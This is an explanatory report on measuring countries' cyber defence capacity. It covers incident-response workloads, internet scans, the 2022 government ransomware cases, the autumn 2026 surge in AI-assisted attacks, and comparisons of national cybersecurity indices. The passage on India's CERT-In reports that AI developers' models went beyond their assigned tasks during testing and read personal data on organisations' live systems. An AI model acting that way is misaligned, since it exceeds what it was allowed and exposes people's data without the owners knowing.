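which gives 100 × (60 ÷ 240), or 25. Before the surge, the team handled 40.

An AI model could halve the time staff spend on each report by looking up the affected product, summarising the report and drafting a reply. Alternatively, it could filter the reports before anyone reads them. Suppose the filter removes three-quarters of the false reports and, by mistake, a tenth of the real ones.

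| Situation | Reports received per week | Reports staff read | Real reports handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| After the surge, no AI tools | 240 | 100 | 25 |
| AI halves the time per report | 240 | 200 | 50 |
| AI filters the reports first | 240 | 99 | 54 |

The filter does slightly better here, but it also discards six real reports a week, and one of them could be from a hospital. An attacker might also write reports designed to fool it. A team could reduce this risk by using both tools, since staff who read faster can handle the extra reports that a less strict filter lets through. In the illustration, every report also takes the same amount of work. If serious incidents need more people than before, as they did at Palo Alto Networks, the team's capacity would fall as demand rises.

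GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes defenders already using AI to analyse network traffic, find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly. However, no small national team appears to have published results from using AI to handle incident reports. The British government's pilot is the closest case, but scanning code is a different job from responding to a queue of incidents at other organisations.

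Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems from the British pilot, which spent more on tokens in a month than four of the teams that Hountomey and colleagues surveyed had for tools in a year. Sorting short written reports should cost far less than scanning large amounts of code. A small team can also prioritise flaws with FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each one.

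Confidentiality could be harder to solve. Incident reports name victims and describe systems that are still vulnerable, so a team that sends them to an AI company abroad may break national law or lose the trust of the people who report to it. The team could instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. But it would need suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, and these teams lack staff most of all.

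### Regional and shared teams

Countries that can't afford a capable team could share one. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which supports cyber security projects in poorer countries, suggests that smaller countries consider subcontracting incident response to a suitable partner. Some countries already share teams for particular sectors, such as finance. AfricaCERT can also act as a "last resort" for incidents on African networks when no other team is available.

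Sharing specialists makes most sense for work that only needs doing once. If ten island states use the same remote-access product, one malware specialist can analyse an attack on it for all of them, and one team can test whether a supposed exploit works. Small states could then use skills they would struggle to recruit at home.

Other parts of the job are harder to move abroad. A regional team usually can't order a telecoms company to identify a customer, and it may not speak the local language or know whom to call at a provincial hospital. Member countries, which may be political rivals, also have to trust it with details of their weaknesses. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey answered by 36 African countries, found that regional bodies lack the authority, funding and technical infrastructure to coordinate a sustained response. INTERPOL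 was writing mainly about police work, but a regional response team would also need all three.

Shared teams can also be overwhelmed when several members have emergencies at once. A single team can handle ten countries that each have one emergency every ten weeks if the emergencies arrive separately, but a flaw in a widely used product can cause all ten in the same week. AI makes this more likely, because attackers can use it to hit many countries at once. The team would then have to decide which member to help first, and each government would want priority.

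African governments are trying both regional and national approaches. The African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities plans a regional team, and Morocco has agreed to host part of it, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion (2026) has set out design options for a regional system that Africa's financial sector could use to share information about attacks. CybAfriqué's *Do cybersecurity agencies make any difference?* (2026) reports that Kenya, Morocco and Algeria moved to create national cybersecurity agencies within about a week of each other in May 2026. A national agency can hold the legal powers and local contacts that a regional team lacks, so the two could work well together, provided they don't compete for the same few specialists.

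## What network scans and attack reports show

Surveys of governments and response teams depend on what officials know and are willing to say. Outsiders can check some of what officials report, because a web or mail server has to reply to anyone who contacts it. Researchers scan these servers, often daily, and sort the results by country. Attack reports, the other main kind of outside evidence, show how a country's defences performed in real attacks.

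### How an internet scan works

Every device that communicates directly over the internet has an address. A scanning program sends a short message to each address on a chosen port, a numbered channel for a particular type of service. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a single well-connected computer can try one port on all of them in under an hour. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses for this, so scanners miss many machines that use only IPv6.

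If a machine replies, the program tries to identify the product from the reply. Many products include their name and version number, and others have a recognisable login page. Researchers then check whether that version has a known flaw. They normally stop there, since breaking in to confirm the flaw would be illegal in many countries. The resulting counts include some patched machines, because some suppliers repair a flaw without changing the version number, and omit some vulnerable ones, because some administrators hide the version.

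Scanners can also find attackers' tools. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that let AI agents break into vulnerable systems with little human help. On 23 November 2026, the scans found about 4,200 exposed copies. Almost half were in Asia, more than a third were in North America, and most of the rest were in Europe. These are the locations of the installed tools, and the attackers and their victims may be elsewhere. Some users are security staff testing their own networks.

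Counts of exposed machines vary by source and by day. ARTEX is the most common of the programs. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed copies in early November. An FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) put the number at over 1,600 at about the same time. Shadowserver's figures imply roughly 2,600 on 22 November. Part of the difference is probably growth, and part may come from different ways of recognising the program. Shadowserver's total for all 15 programs also rose by about 500 in one day, mostly because its count for one of them tripled. A small difference between two countries' counts on a single day is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference between them.

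### From an address to a country

Five regional registries give blocks of IP addresses to telecoms companies and other large users, and record a country for each block. Commercial databases refine these records with other clues, such as how long a signal takes to arrive. They usually get the country right for a home broadband line, but are less accurate when a company registers its addresses in one country and uses them in another.

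Cloud hosting causes a deeper problem because scanners assign a server to the country where it is located. If the health ministry of a small island state rents a server in Sydney and forgets to update it, a scanner will count the server as Australian, making Australia look slightly worse and the island slightly better. The more a government relies on foreign hosting, the less a scan of its country's addresses shows about that government's security.

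The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists about 100 IP addresses linked to recent attacks, but cautions that cloud companies may since have reassigned some to harmless customers.

Counts of infected devices can be too low on mobile networks, because an operator may put thousands of phones behind one shared address. A hundred infected phones can then look like one. Peacock (2024), in a brief on corruption and cybersecurity for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that most internet access in poorer countries is through mobile phones. This error therefore probably makes those countries appear to have fewer infections than they do. On home broadband, counts can be too high, because one infected laptop may appear under several addresses in a week.

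### What scanners can count

| What researchers count | How they find it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed services | A login page or database replies to the scan | Owners want some services to be public |
| Outdated software | The reply includes a version with a known flaw | Hidden version numbers, or repairs that leave the number unchanged |
| Patch lag | They repeat the scan and see how fast the vulnerable machines disappear | Some owners switch a machine off instead of patching it |
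| Infected machines | They take over an address that malware contacts and log the machines that call in | Shared and changing addresses |
| Secure settings | They test whether a server offers proper encryption or signatures | The hosting company may have chosen the settings |

Researchers also run honeypots, decoy machines that record whoever attacks them. Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack programs.

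None of these methods reaches a network behind a firewall. A hospital can have a well-maintained website while all its internal computers run old software. Scans also can't show whether anyone would notice an intruder or whether the backups work. Scans measure exposure quite directly, but exposure is only a small part of a country's cyber defence capacity.

Raw counts tend to make countries with few systems look more secure than they are. In a hypothetical example, one country has 20,000 vulnerable mail servers out of 2 million, and another has 400 out of 8,000. The first has 50 times as many vulnerable servers, but they are only 1% of its total, compared with 5% in the second. Shadowserver's public dashboard gives counts for each country, so anyone comparing countries has to find a suitable total and divide by it. In very small countries even the percentages fluctuate widely, because one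 hosting company can update half the country's servers in an afternoon.

### Secure settings by region

The ITU report on the 2024 index includes a few scan results alongside the government answers that make up the scores. One set of results concerns DNSSEC, which protects the domain name system. That system turns a website's name into its numerical address, and an attacker who forges its replies can send visitors to a fake bank or ministry website. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to the replies so that computers can detect forgeries.

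In November 2023, the security company Dreamlab Technologies found that 0.43% of providers in Africa had implemented DNSSEC, compared with 1.52% in Asia and the Pacific, 11.28% in Europe and 13.13% in the CIS. The CIS had the highest share of the four regions, although ITU placed none of its countries in Tier 1, compared with 20 in Europe and 11 in Asia and the Pacific.

Part of the explanation may be that governments have limited influence over this setting. The organisations that run the Swedish and Dutch national domains gave discounts for domain names signed with DNSSEC, and adoption there rose. A single large hosting company can also raise adoption by turning DNSSEC on for all its customers.

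The figures are also hard to interpret because ITU doesn't explain what it means by a "provider". The term could mean a company that hosts and signs domain names, or an internet company that checks the signatures for its users, and counting one or the other can give very different results. The figures are now three years old. DNSSEC also doesn't protect against a stolen password or an unpatched server, so a region could do well on it and still be easy to attack.

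ITU's figures show that between 14% and 35% of mail services in every region used weak or no encryption, and no more than 4.6% used the recommended setup. In a separate check in January 2023, fewer than 0.7% of websites had a security.txt file, which tells anyone who finds a flaw whom to contact. People who can't work out where to send a report may give up, which matters more now that AI models find so many flaws.

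### How quickly countries patch

Patch lag would be a more useful measure, since every country has to install its own patches. Researchers can estimate it by scanning for the same flaw every day after the patch comes out. Suppose two countries each start with 1,000 vulnerable servers:

| Vulnerable servers left | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the patch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 7 days | 500 | 900 |
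| After 30 days | 100 | 600 |

Country A halved its number of vulnerable servers in a week, and country B has not done so after a month. The time taken to halve the number is a fair comparison between large and small countries because it doesn't depend on how many vulnerable servers each started with. But a drop in the count doesn't always mean that owners patched their servers. Some owners shut them down instead, and attackers sometimes patch a machine they have broken into, to keep rivals out.

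Published comparisons of this kind are scarce, and most country figures show only how many machines were vulnerable on a given day. Some indirect evidence suggests that patch lags are long in poorer countries. Peacock points out that pirated software usually has no connection to the vendor and so doesn't receive updates, and that WannaCry, a worm that first spread in 2017, still works in some countries. Peacock blames corrupt purchasing, in which officials take kickbacks for buying unlicensed or obsolete products. This mechanism is plausible, but the brief doesn't measure patch lags. Peacock also acknowledges that there are few studies of corruption in software purchasing, and relies partly on 13 years of managing technology projects in four post-Soviet countries.

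Even country A may now be patching too slowly. Half of its servers were still vulnerable a week after the patch came out. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

### Three governments that lost their systems in 2022

In April 2022, a ransomware group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files, and the criminals demand money for the key. The ministry had to shut down its tax and customs systems, so importers went back to paper forms and goods piled up at the ports. The attackers hit about 27 public bodies in all. Costa Rica refused to pay, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency when he took office in May.

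At the end of that month, a second attack hit the social security fund, which runs Costa Rica's public hospitals, and staff had to switch off the digital medical records. The main tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the first attack. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped.

Albania's attackers wanted to do damage rather than make money. In July 2022, they encrypted and wiped government data, and officials closed the main online portal for public services to contain the attack. Only two months earlier, the government had stopped offering many of these services in person, so people had few other ways to get official documents. Services began to return within days, with help from Microsoft and the FBI, but another attack disrupted the border police's computers in September. The American and British governments blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

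American investigators found that the intruders had entered Albania's network about 14 months before the July attack, through a flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing documents. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in 2019, about two years before the intruders got in. Albania's defenders did not notice them during those 14 months.

Peacock describes how hackers encrypted the government networks of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of about 300,000 people, in November 2022. The country lost most of its public services, and officials turned to private email accounts and paper. The disruption lasted more than a month, and Australia sent specialists to help. Vanuatu had only recently become so dependent on these systems, which let islanders pay taxes or request government documents by phone instead of travelling for a day or two.

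In the 2020 edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index, the latest at the time of the attacks, Costa Rica scored about 67, Albania 64 and Vanuatu 13. The cut-offs that ITU later adopted would have put Costa Rica and Albania in Tier 3 and Vanuatu in Tier 5. Costa Rica had the highest score of the three, about two-thirds of the available points, but it lost its tax system for two months and took the longest to recover. It also had more systems to restore and faced two serious attacks. Three cases are too few to show whether the index predicts anything, especially since the attackers succeeded in all three.

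All three governments needed foreign help, and they got it partly because their emergencies came months apart. A government in the same position in October 2026, when private response firms had run out of staff, might have waited much longer for help.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026, Britain's NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a similar rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

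The two statements can both be right, because attacks on familiar weaknesses can increase without any increase in the use of newly discovered flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agency attributed the rise to freely available attack programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the rise was.

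The best figures come from Japan, whose Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a data breach within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's totals for unauthorised access, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the figure for September.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
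|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to early October. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise, since the legal duty to report was already in place. The 830 reports may overstate the number of separate attacks, because if an attacker breaks into one cloud company, each customer whose data was there may have to file its own report. Some companies may also have discovered old intrusions when they checked their systems after hearing about other victims. But the figures leave out financial and telecoms firms, so the full total of reports is higher.

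Many of the breaches probably involved AI tools, but the commission's figures don't count those separately. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for each breach that affected them.

A second count for Japan is much lower. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives 193 incidents for all of October, up 138% on September. The commission received more than four times as many reports in half the month. The two counts evidently use different definitions or sources. Both show a sharp rise in attacks, but comparing one country's figure from the first kind of count with another country's figure from the second would be meaningless.

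On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The FBI called the technology "super intelligence", but the techniques it described were mostly ordinary ones carried out very quickly, such as trying common passwords on many accounts. It gave no number of victims in the warning. In its November alert, the FBI reported that attackers using ARTEX had stolen the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. It also reported that a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service had led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

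India's national response team, CERT-In, reported two types of incident on 15 October. Its *Advisories* describes criminals who used open-source AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money, doing in a few hours what had previously taken days. Some victims did not clean up their systems completely, and the attackers returned within days on a larger scale. The other incidents were accidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer. During testing, AI developers' models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, on Indian organisations' live systems. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) describes this as the first time India had disclosed an incident carried out by an AI agent rather than a human.

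allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Kenya's communications regulator recorded 2.6 billion "cyber threat events" from July to September, or more than 300 a second, up 14% on the previous quarter. More than 98% of them fall under "system attacks", a category that must consist largely of automated attempts, most of which probably fail. Japanese companies file reports after an intrusion, so Kenya's 2.6 billion events are not comparable with Japan's 830 reports. The 14% rise may still be informative if the regulator counted events the same way in both quarters.

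### Why few reports may not mean few attacks

An attack enters the statistics only if the victim notices it and then tells someone who keeps count. In simplified form:

reported attacks = successful attacks × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose one country suffers 1,000 successful attacks, detects 60% of them and reports 80% of those. It will report 480 attacks. A second country suffers 2,000, detects 15% and reports 20% of those, so it will report 60. The second country appears eight times safer, although it suffered twice as many attacks.

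In the Indian cases, CERT-In found that none of the organisations whose systems the AI developers' models had entered noticed the intrusion. In each case, the developer found the intrusion in its own records and told the Indian authorities, which a criminal would not have done. Without these disclosures, India's published count of these intrusions would have been zero. The cases do not show what share of all attacks Indian organisations miss, because the total number of attacks is unknown.

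The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) draws on an Anthropic report about people misusing its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. Countries in the case studies included Kenya, Sudan, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Anthropic can see this activity only when people use its own models, and attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with a developer.

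Reporting duties differ too. Japanese companies must report a breach to a regulator within a few days. ITU found that some countries with data protection laws have not clearly defined how soon an organisation must report a breach, or which authority should deal with it. Where reporting is not required, a company has good reason to keep quiet, since customers may leave if they find out. A new reporting law will therefore make a country's figures look worse, even if its defences have improved.

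Figures for financial losses have the same problem. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites INTERPOL figures showing that reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $16.6 billion in losses in the United States for 2024, more than 80 times the African figure for that year. Americans have more money and keep more of it online, but Africa has over four times as many people, so a gap this large probably also reflects unreported crime.

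INTERPOL also found that AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. Police often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI to write a message, so that figure is better treated as an informed impression than a measurement. AI-driven break-ins are currently easier to recognise. The NCSC describes the popular attack programs as noisy, and the FBI notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in the records of a server it has attacked. If attackers switch to tools that are harder to detect, the number of known AI attacks could fall even as the real number rises.

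### Whether poorer countries are attacked most

Peacock writes that the Global South now ranks first in cyberattacks both per institution and per person, but the evidence is much narrower than the claim. If the claim is true, the countries with the fewest defenders would also face the most attacks.

For attacks per person, Peacock cites a 2022 book, but describes the finding as Latin America and the Caribbean having the most attacks per internet user. If only half of a country's people use the internet, its rate per user is twice its rate per person, so measuring attacks per user makes less connected countries look more heavily attacked.

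The finding on attacks per institution applies to Africa and comes from an April 2023 post by Check Point, a company that sells security products. Check Point collects its figures from the systems of its customers, which are organisations that can afford commercial protection. In Africa, these may be mostly banks, telecoms companies and government bodies, which attract more attacks than a typical business. The figures count attempted attacks, including those that the products blocked.

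Peacock then combines two regional results into a statement about the Global South, which the brief defines as every country outside the 60 least corrupt in Transparency International's index. The regions don't match that definition, which includes Hungary. It excludes Uruguay, although attacks on Uruguay presumably count towards the Latin American figure. When Peacock wrote, it also excluded Costa Rica, the best-known victim of 2022.

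The data are more than three years old, and the attacks of autumn 2026 do not fit Peacock's claim well. Haberler reports that Japan has overtaken the United States in attacks per person, and both are rich countries. But rich countries also detect and report more of the attacks they suffer, so this doesn't refute the claim.

Rates per person are especially misleading for very small states. Vanuatu's rate is zero in a year without a government-wide attack, but a single attack gives it the same rate as more than 1,000 such attacks would give the United States.

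The evidence supports only the claim that, in early 2023, African organisations using one company's products faced more attempted attacks, on average, than its customers elsewhere. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by placing identical honeypots, or decoy systems, in every country and counting the attempted attacks on each. The results would not depend on who buys security products or whether victims report attacks. But they would cover only attackers who search the internet for any vulnerable machine, and would miss a group targeting a particular finance ministry.

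## Other national indices, and tests of whether they measure defence

Other organisations besides ITU score countries on cybersecurity. They use different evidence, and some rate a government's ability to attack as well as to defend, so a country can do well on one index and badly on another. Researchers have compared several of these scores with malware, reported incidents and economic growth to test whether countries with better scores are better protected.

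### How the main alternatives work

The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation that advises governments, runs the National Cyber Security Index. *Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues) describes the index as a measure of how prepared countries are to prevent threats and manage incidents, which the academy bases on laws, official documents and official websites. All this evidence is public, unlike ITU's, so outsiders can check the scores, but a country gets no credit for work it doesn't publicise. A good score means that outsiders can find proof of the right laws, bodies and procedures, which is close to what ITU means by commitment.

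The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre relies on expert workshops for its Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, first published in 2014. Two to four assessors usually spend three or four days in a country and hold about ten two-hour sessions with 5 to 15 people each. Participants include officials, police, the national incident response team, companies that run critical infrastructure, and academics. At least two groups discuss each of the model's five dimensions (policy, culture, skills, law and technology). The assessors decide which accounts are most credible rather than averaging the answers, check them against documents, and place the country at one of five stages, from start-up through formative, established and strategic to dynamic.

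In these sessions, assessors may learn that a law exists but nobody enforces it, which ITU's document checks would miss. In a formal review, a group of items also gets the stage of its weakest item, so unlike in the GCI, strength on one item can't make up for weakness on another. However, the assessors have to agree the ratings with the government, which then publishes the report. This step can take up to an extra year, and officials may use it to argue for a higher stage. A good score means well-informed people in the country convinced the assessors that its institutions are well developed. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) reports more than 120 of these assessments in over 85 countries.

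Two other organisations rate national cyber power, a broader idea that includes spying and attack. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, combines measures of what a country can do and what it seems to intend. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (Ruohonen, 2020) describes the centre's 2020 data, which cover 29 countries. The variables include the number of staff in military cyber forces, the age of the national cyber command, patent applications, the number of security companies, and the number of sophisticated attacks publicly attributed to the state. A country can therefore look more powerful because it has been publicly blamed for attacks. Ruohonen preferred these data to ITU's because the Belfer Center publishes the individual variables and a codebook with its sources.

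The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, relied on its analysts' judgement to assess 15 countries in 2021. It sorted them into three tiers, with the United States alone at the top. The analysts looked at seven areas, including strategy, intelligence, offensive capability and dependence on digital technology, but only one covered security and resilience. A high place in either assessment means that a government can pursue its aims through computer networks, but the country's hospitals may still be unable to restore their records after an attack.

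### What leaders think of their own countries

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consultancy Accenture, reports an opinion survey that asked leaders how confident they were that their country could respond to a major attack. The Forum's press release about the survey, *New Report*, puts the share with low confidence at 31%. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* gives the previous year's share as a quarter and reports that confidence was high in the Middle East and North Africa and particularly low in Latin America and the Caribbean.

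This regional pattern partly matches the GCI. ITU placed eight Arab states in its top tier, and Vergara Cobos's World Bank book *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* notes that Latin America and the Caribbean has the lowest GCI scores of any region. But the match doesn't confirm either result, because leaders may be reacting to the same strategies and new agencies that ITU awards points for. Few leaders can know whether a ministry's backups work. Leaders in Latin America also saw Costa Rica lose its tax system for two months in 2022, so their low confidence may partly reflect experience that leaders elsewhere don't have.

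### Countries that the indices place very differently

North Korea is in the bottom tier of the GCI, but the IISS, which assessed 15 countries, put it in the same tier as Japan. North Korea publishes little about its laws and institutions, so it earns few points from ITU. The IISS also considered North Korea's ability to attack, and the country's hackers have a long record of stealing money and secrets abroad. Neither result shows how well North Korea could defend its own networks.

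Japan is in the top tier of the GCI and the bottom tier of the IISS assessment. It has the laws, strategy and teams that ITU counts. But for constitutional and political reasons, Japan had long limited what its armed forces and intelligence services could do, which matters a lot in an assessment of power.

Bangladesh is in Tier 1 of the GCI, although Oxford's assessors placed it between the start-up and formative stages in 2018. Bangladesh probably made real progress between the two assessments. The methods also differ, since Oxford's higher stages require institutions to be well established, not just to exist.

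The indices also differ in which countries they cover. Rwanda has a higher GCI score than Israel, which the IISS put in its second tier, alongside Britain and China. But the IISS did not assess Rwanda, or any other African country, in 2021, so a country's absence from the power assessments does not amount to a low score.

### How closely the indices agree

Creese and colleagues averaged the Oxford ratings into a single score for each of 73 countries. In the 72 countries that also had a GCI score, the correlation between the two was 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and one around 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two indices have in common, which is about 45%.

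The Oxford score correlated more strongly with two measures of digital development. The correlation was 0.80 with the World Economic Forum's Networked Readiness Index, which covers the use and impact of digital technology, and 0.82 with the number of secure web servers (on a logarithmic scale). Creese and colleagues treat all three results as support for their score. But the results would be similar if the score mainly reflected how rich and digital a country is.

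Some researchers compare only the order of the countries, using a rank correlation. Suppose two indices rank five countries:

| Country | Rank in first index | Rank in second index | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If no countries are tied, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

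where n is the number of countries. Here the squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. The two indices mostly agree, but they disagree about which country is best. If the second index had put the countries in reverse order, the result would have been −1.

Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, scored 57 countries from 0 to 4 on their readiness to switch to post-quantum cryptography. This is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. The scores were based on each country's strategy, inventory of existing encryption, adoption of new standards, actual use of the new encryption and trained staff. Their rank correlation with the Estonian index was 0.70 across 49 countries, but only 0.48 with the GCI tiers.

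The figure is lower partly because countries in the same tier can differ widely in how ready they are to replace their encryption. More than half of the 57 countries are in Tier 1, and their readiness scores run from 0.4 for Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda to 3.8 for the United States.

The 0.70 may in turn be too high, because some of the agreement may reflect how much governments publish in widely read languages. Bouke and the Estonian index both rely on public evidence, so a country that publishes little will tend to score low on both, whatever it can do. Bouke searched mainly in English, with some Arabic and French government sources, and gave the lower score when no public evidence supported a higher one.

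Bouke also scored countries on whether they can design, build and test the new encryption themselves. This score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the Estonian index but only 0.22 with the GCI tiers, which was not statistically significant. (A correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as strong.) By Bouke's assessment, Taiwan can design and build such encryption, but it has no score in either the GCI or the Estonian index.

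Like cybersecurity indices, indices of countries' readiness for AI agree only weakly with each other. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven AI readiness indices that found average correlations of 33% to 47%.

### Whether a second assessor would give the same score

Two indices can agree even if each contains a lot of error, so their correlation doesn't show how reliable either one is. The direct test is to have a second person score the same countries, as Bouke did for the encryption scores.

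An independent coder scored 20 of the countries again, making 220 separate judgements on the same scale from 0 to 4. The two coders gave exactly the same score 53% of the time, and were within one level of each other 90% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so Bouke also reported kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

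If two coders agreed 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa would be 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. Bouke used a version in which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Overall kappa was 0.65, which is reasonable for judgements of this kind, but it varied by subject, from 0.74 for control over post-quantum encryption to 0.39 for general ability in cryptography.

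Small differences in scoring changed how countries near the cut-off were classed, as can happen with the GCI tiers. Bouke classes a country as a "maker" of post-quantum encryption if it reaches level 3 in design, building or testing and has an institution that sustains the work. The two coders disagreed about this label for six of the 20 countries. On the second coder's scores, Brazil and Vietnam lost it, while Argentina, Israel, Malaysia and Singapore gained it.

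The second coder did not score readiness, so it is unclear how reliable the scores behind the 0.70 and 0.48 correlations are.

Creese and colleagues checked a different kind of consistency in the Oxford ratings, the correlations between the five dimensions (policy, culture, skills, law and technology). These were between 0.75 and 0.88, which the researchers took as a reason to combine the dimensions into one score. But a country could easily be good at one dimension and bad at another. The high correlations may mean that the dimensions do develop together, or that assessors form a general impression of a country and let it influence every rating.

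### Testing the Oxford score against malware and other outcomes

Creese and colleagues also made one of the few attempts to test whether a national score predicts what happens to computer users. The Oxford centre and its partners had reviewed 42 of the 73 countries in the study. The other 31, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, had answered a questionnaire from the Organization of American States. Only 11 of the 73 were high-income countries, and 58 scored below 2 out of 5, so the study provides little evidence about differences among rich countries with strong institutions.

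The researchers used regression to estimate the links between the score and six outcomes, holding constant income per person, the number of internet users and the share of the population online.

| Outcome | Countries | Estimated difference for a country one stage higher | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of software that is unlicensed | 40 | 18 percentage points lower | Yes |
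| Share of computers that encounter malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower | No |
| Individuals' use of digital technology (1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Businesses' use (1 to 7) | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government's use (1 to 7) | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |
| Political voice and accountability (−2.5 to 2.5) | 73 | 0.56 higher | Yes |

Creese and colleagues concluded that building cybersecurity capacity improves users' experience. But malware, the only one of the six outcomes that comes close to measuring defence, is also the only one without a significant result. The true difference for malware could plausibly be anything from about 15 points lower to 5 points higher, so the study can't rule out either a large benefit or none.

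The malware figures come from computers running Microsoft's security products, and count how often those products encountered malware, including malware they blocked. A well-defended computer that is attacked often would therefore look bad on this measure. The figures also date from 2015 to 2017, while the Oxford reviews continued until 2020, so in some countries the researchers measured the outcome before the capacity that was supposed to cause it.

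The result for unlicensed software is relevant to defence because such software often misses security updates. The result for political voice is less useful, because countries already score higher on the Oxford model if their laws protect freedom of expression, so some link is built in. The link with digital technology could run in either direction, since a country that depends more on computers has more reason to protect them. Shillair, Esteve-González and colleagues tested the model's education and training dimension against internet use, which is not a measure of defence either.

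### How income can make an index look valid

Rich countries tend to have higher index scores and newer, licensed software. High scores could therefore correlate with low malware rates even if nothing the index measured affected malware.

Income alone could account for nearly all of the correlation between the Oxford score and malware, based on the correlations that Creese and colleagues published. Among the 41 countries with malware data, the score had a correlation of −0.42 with malware, which on its own looks like moderately good evidence for the score. Income had a correlation of 0.85 with the score and −0.46 with malware. If income were the only connection between the score and malware, their expected correlation would be 0.85 × −0.46, or −0.39.

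A partial correlation gives the link that remains after allowing for income:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the score and malware, r₂ between the score and income, and r₃ between malware and income. The result is about −0.06, close to zero. The same calculation for unlicensed software gives about −0.55, so that correlation remains after accounting for income.

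The Oxford score may still be a useful measure of defence despite this result. Money may reduce malware partly by paying for trained staff and working institutions. If so, adjusting for income removes some of the effect that researchers are looking for. To separate the effects of income and defence, they would need to compare many countries with similar incomes and very different scores, or measure the same countries before and after they improved.

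Income and the number of internet users together explain 68% of the variation in the Oxford score. In *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building*, Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González (2021) later studied 78 countries and found that development and the scale of internet use best explained differences in attitudes to cybersecurity, such as trust in the internet. They also found that some countries were more mature, and others less, than these two factors would predict. These exceptions may be more informative than comparing a rich country with a poor one, such as Switzerland with Uganda, because they show what governments have achieved with the money they have.

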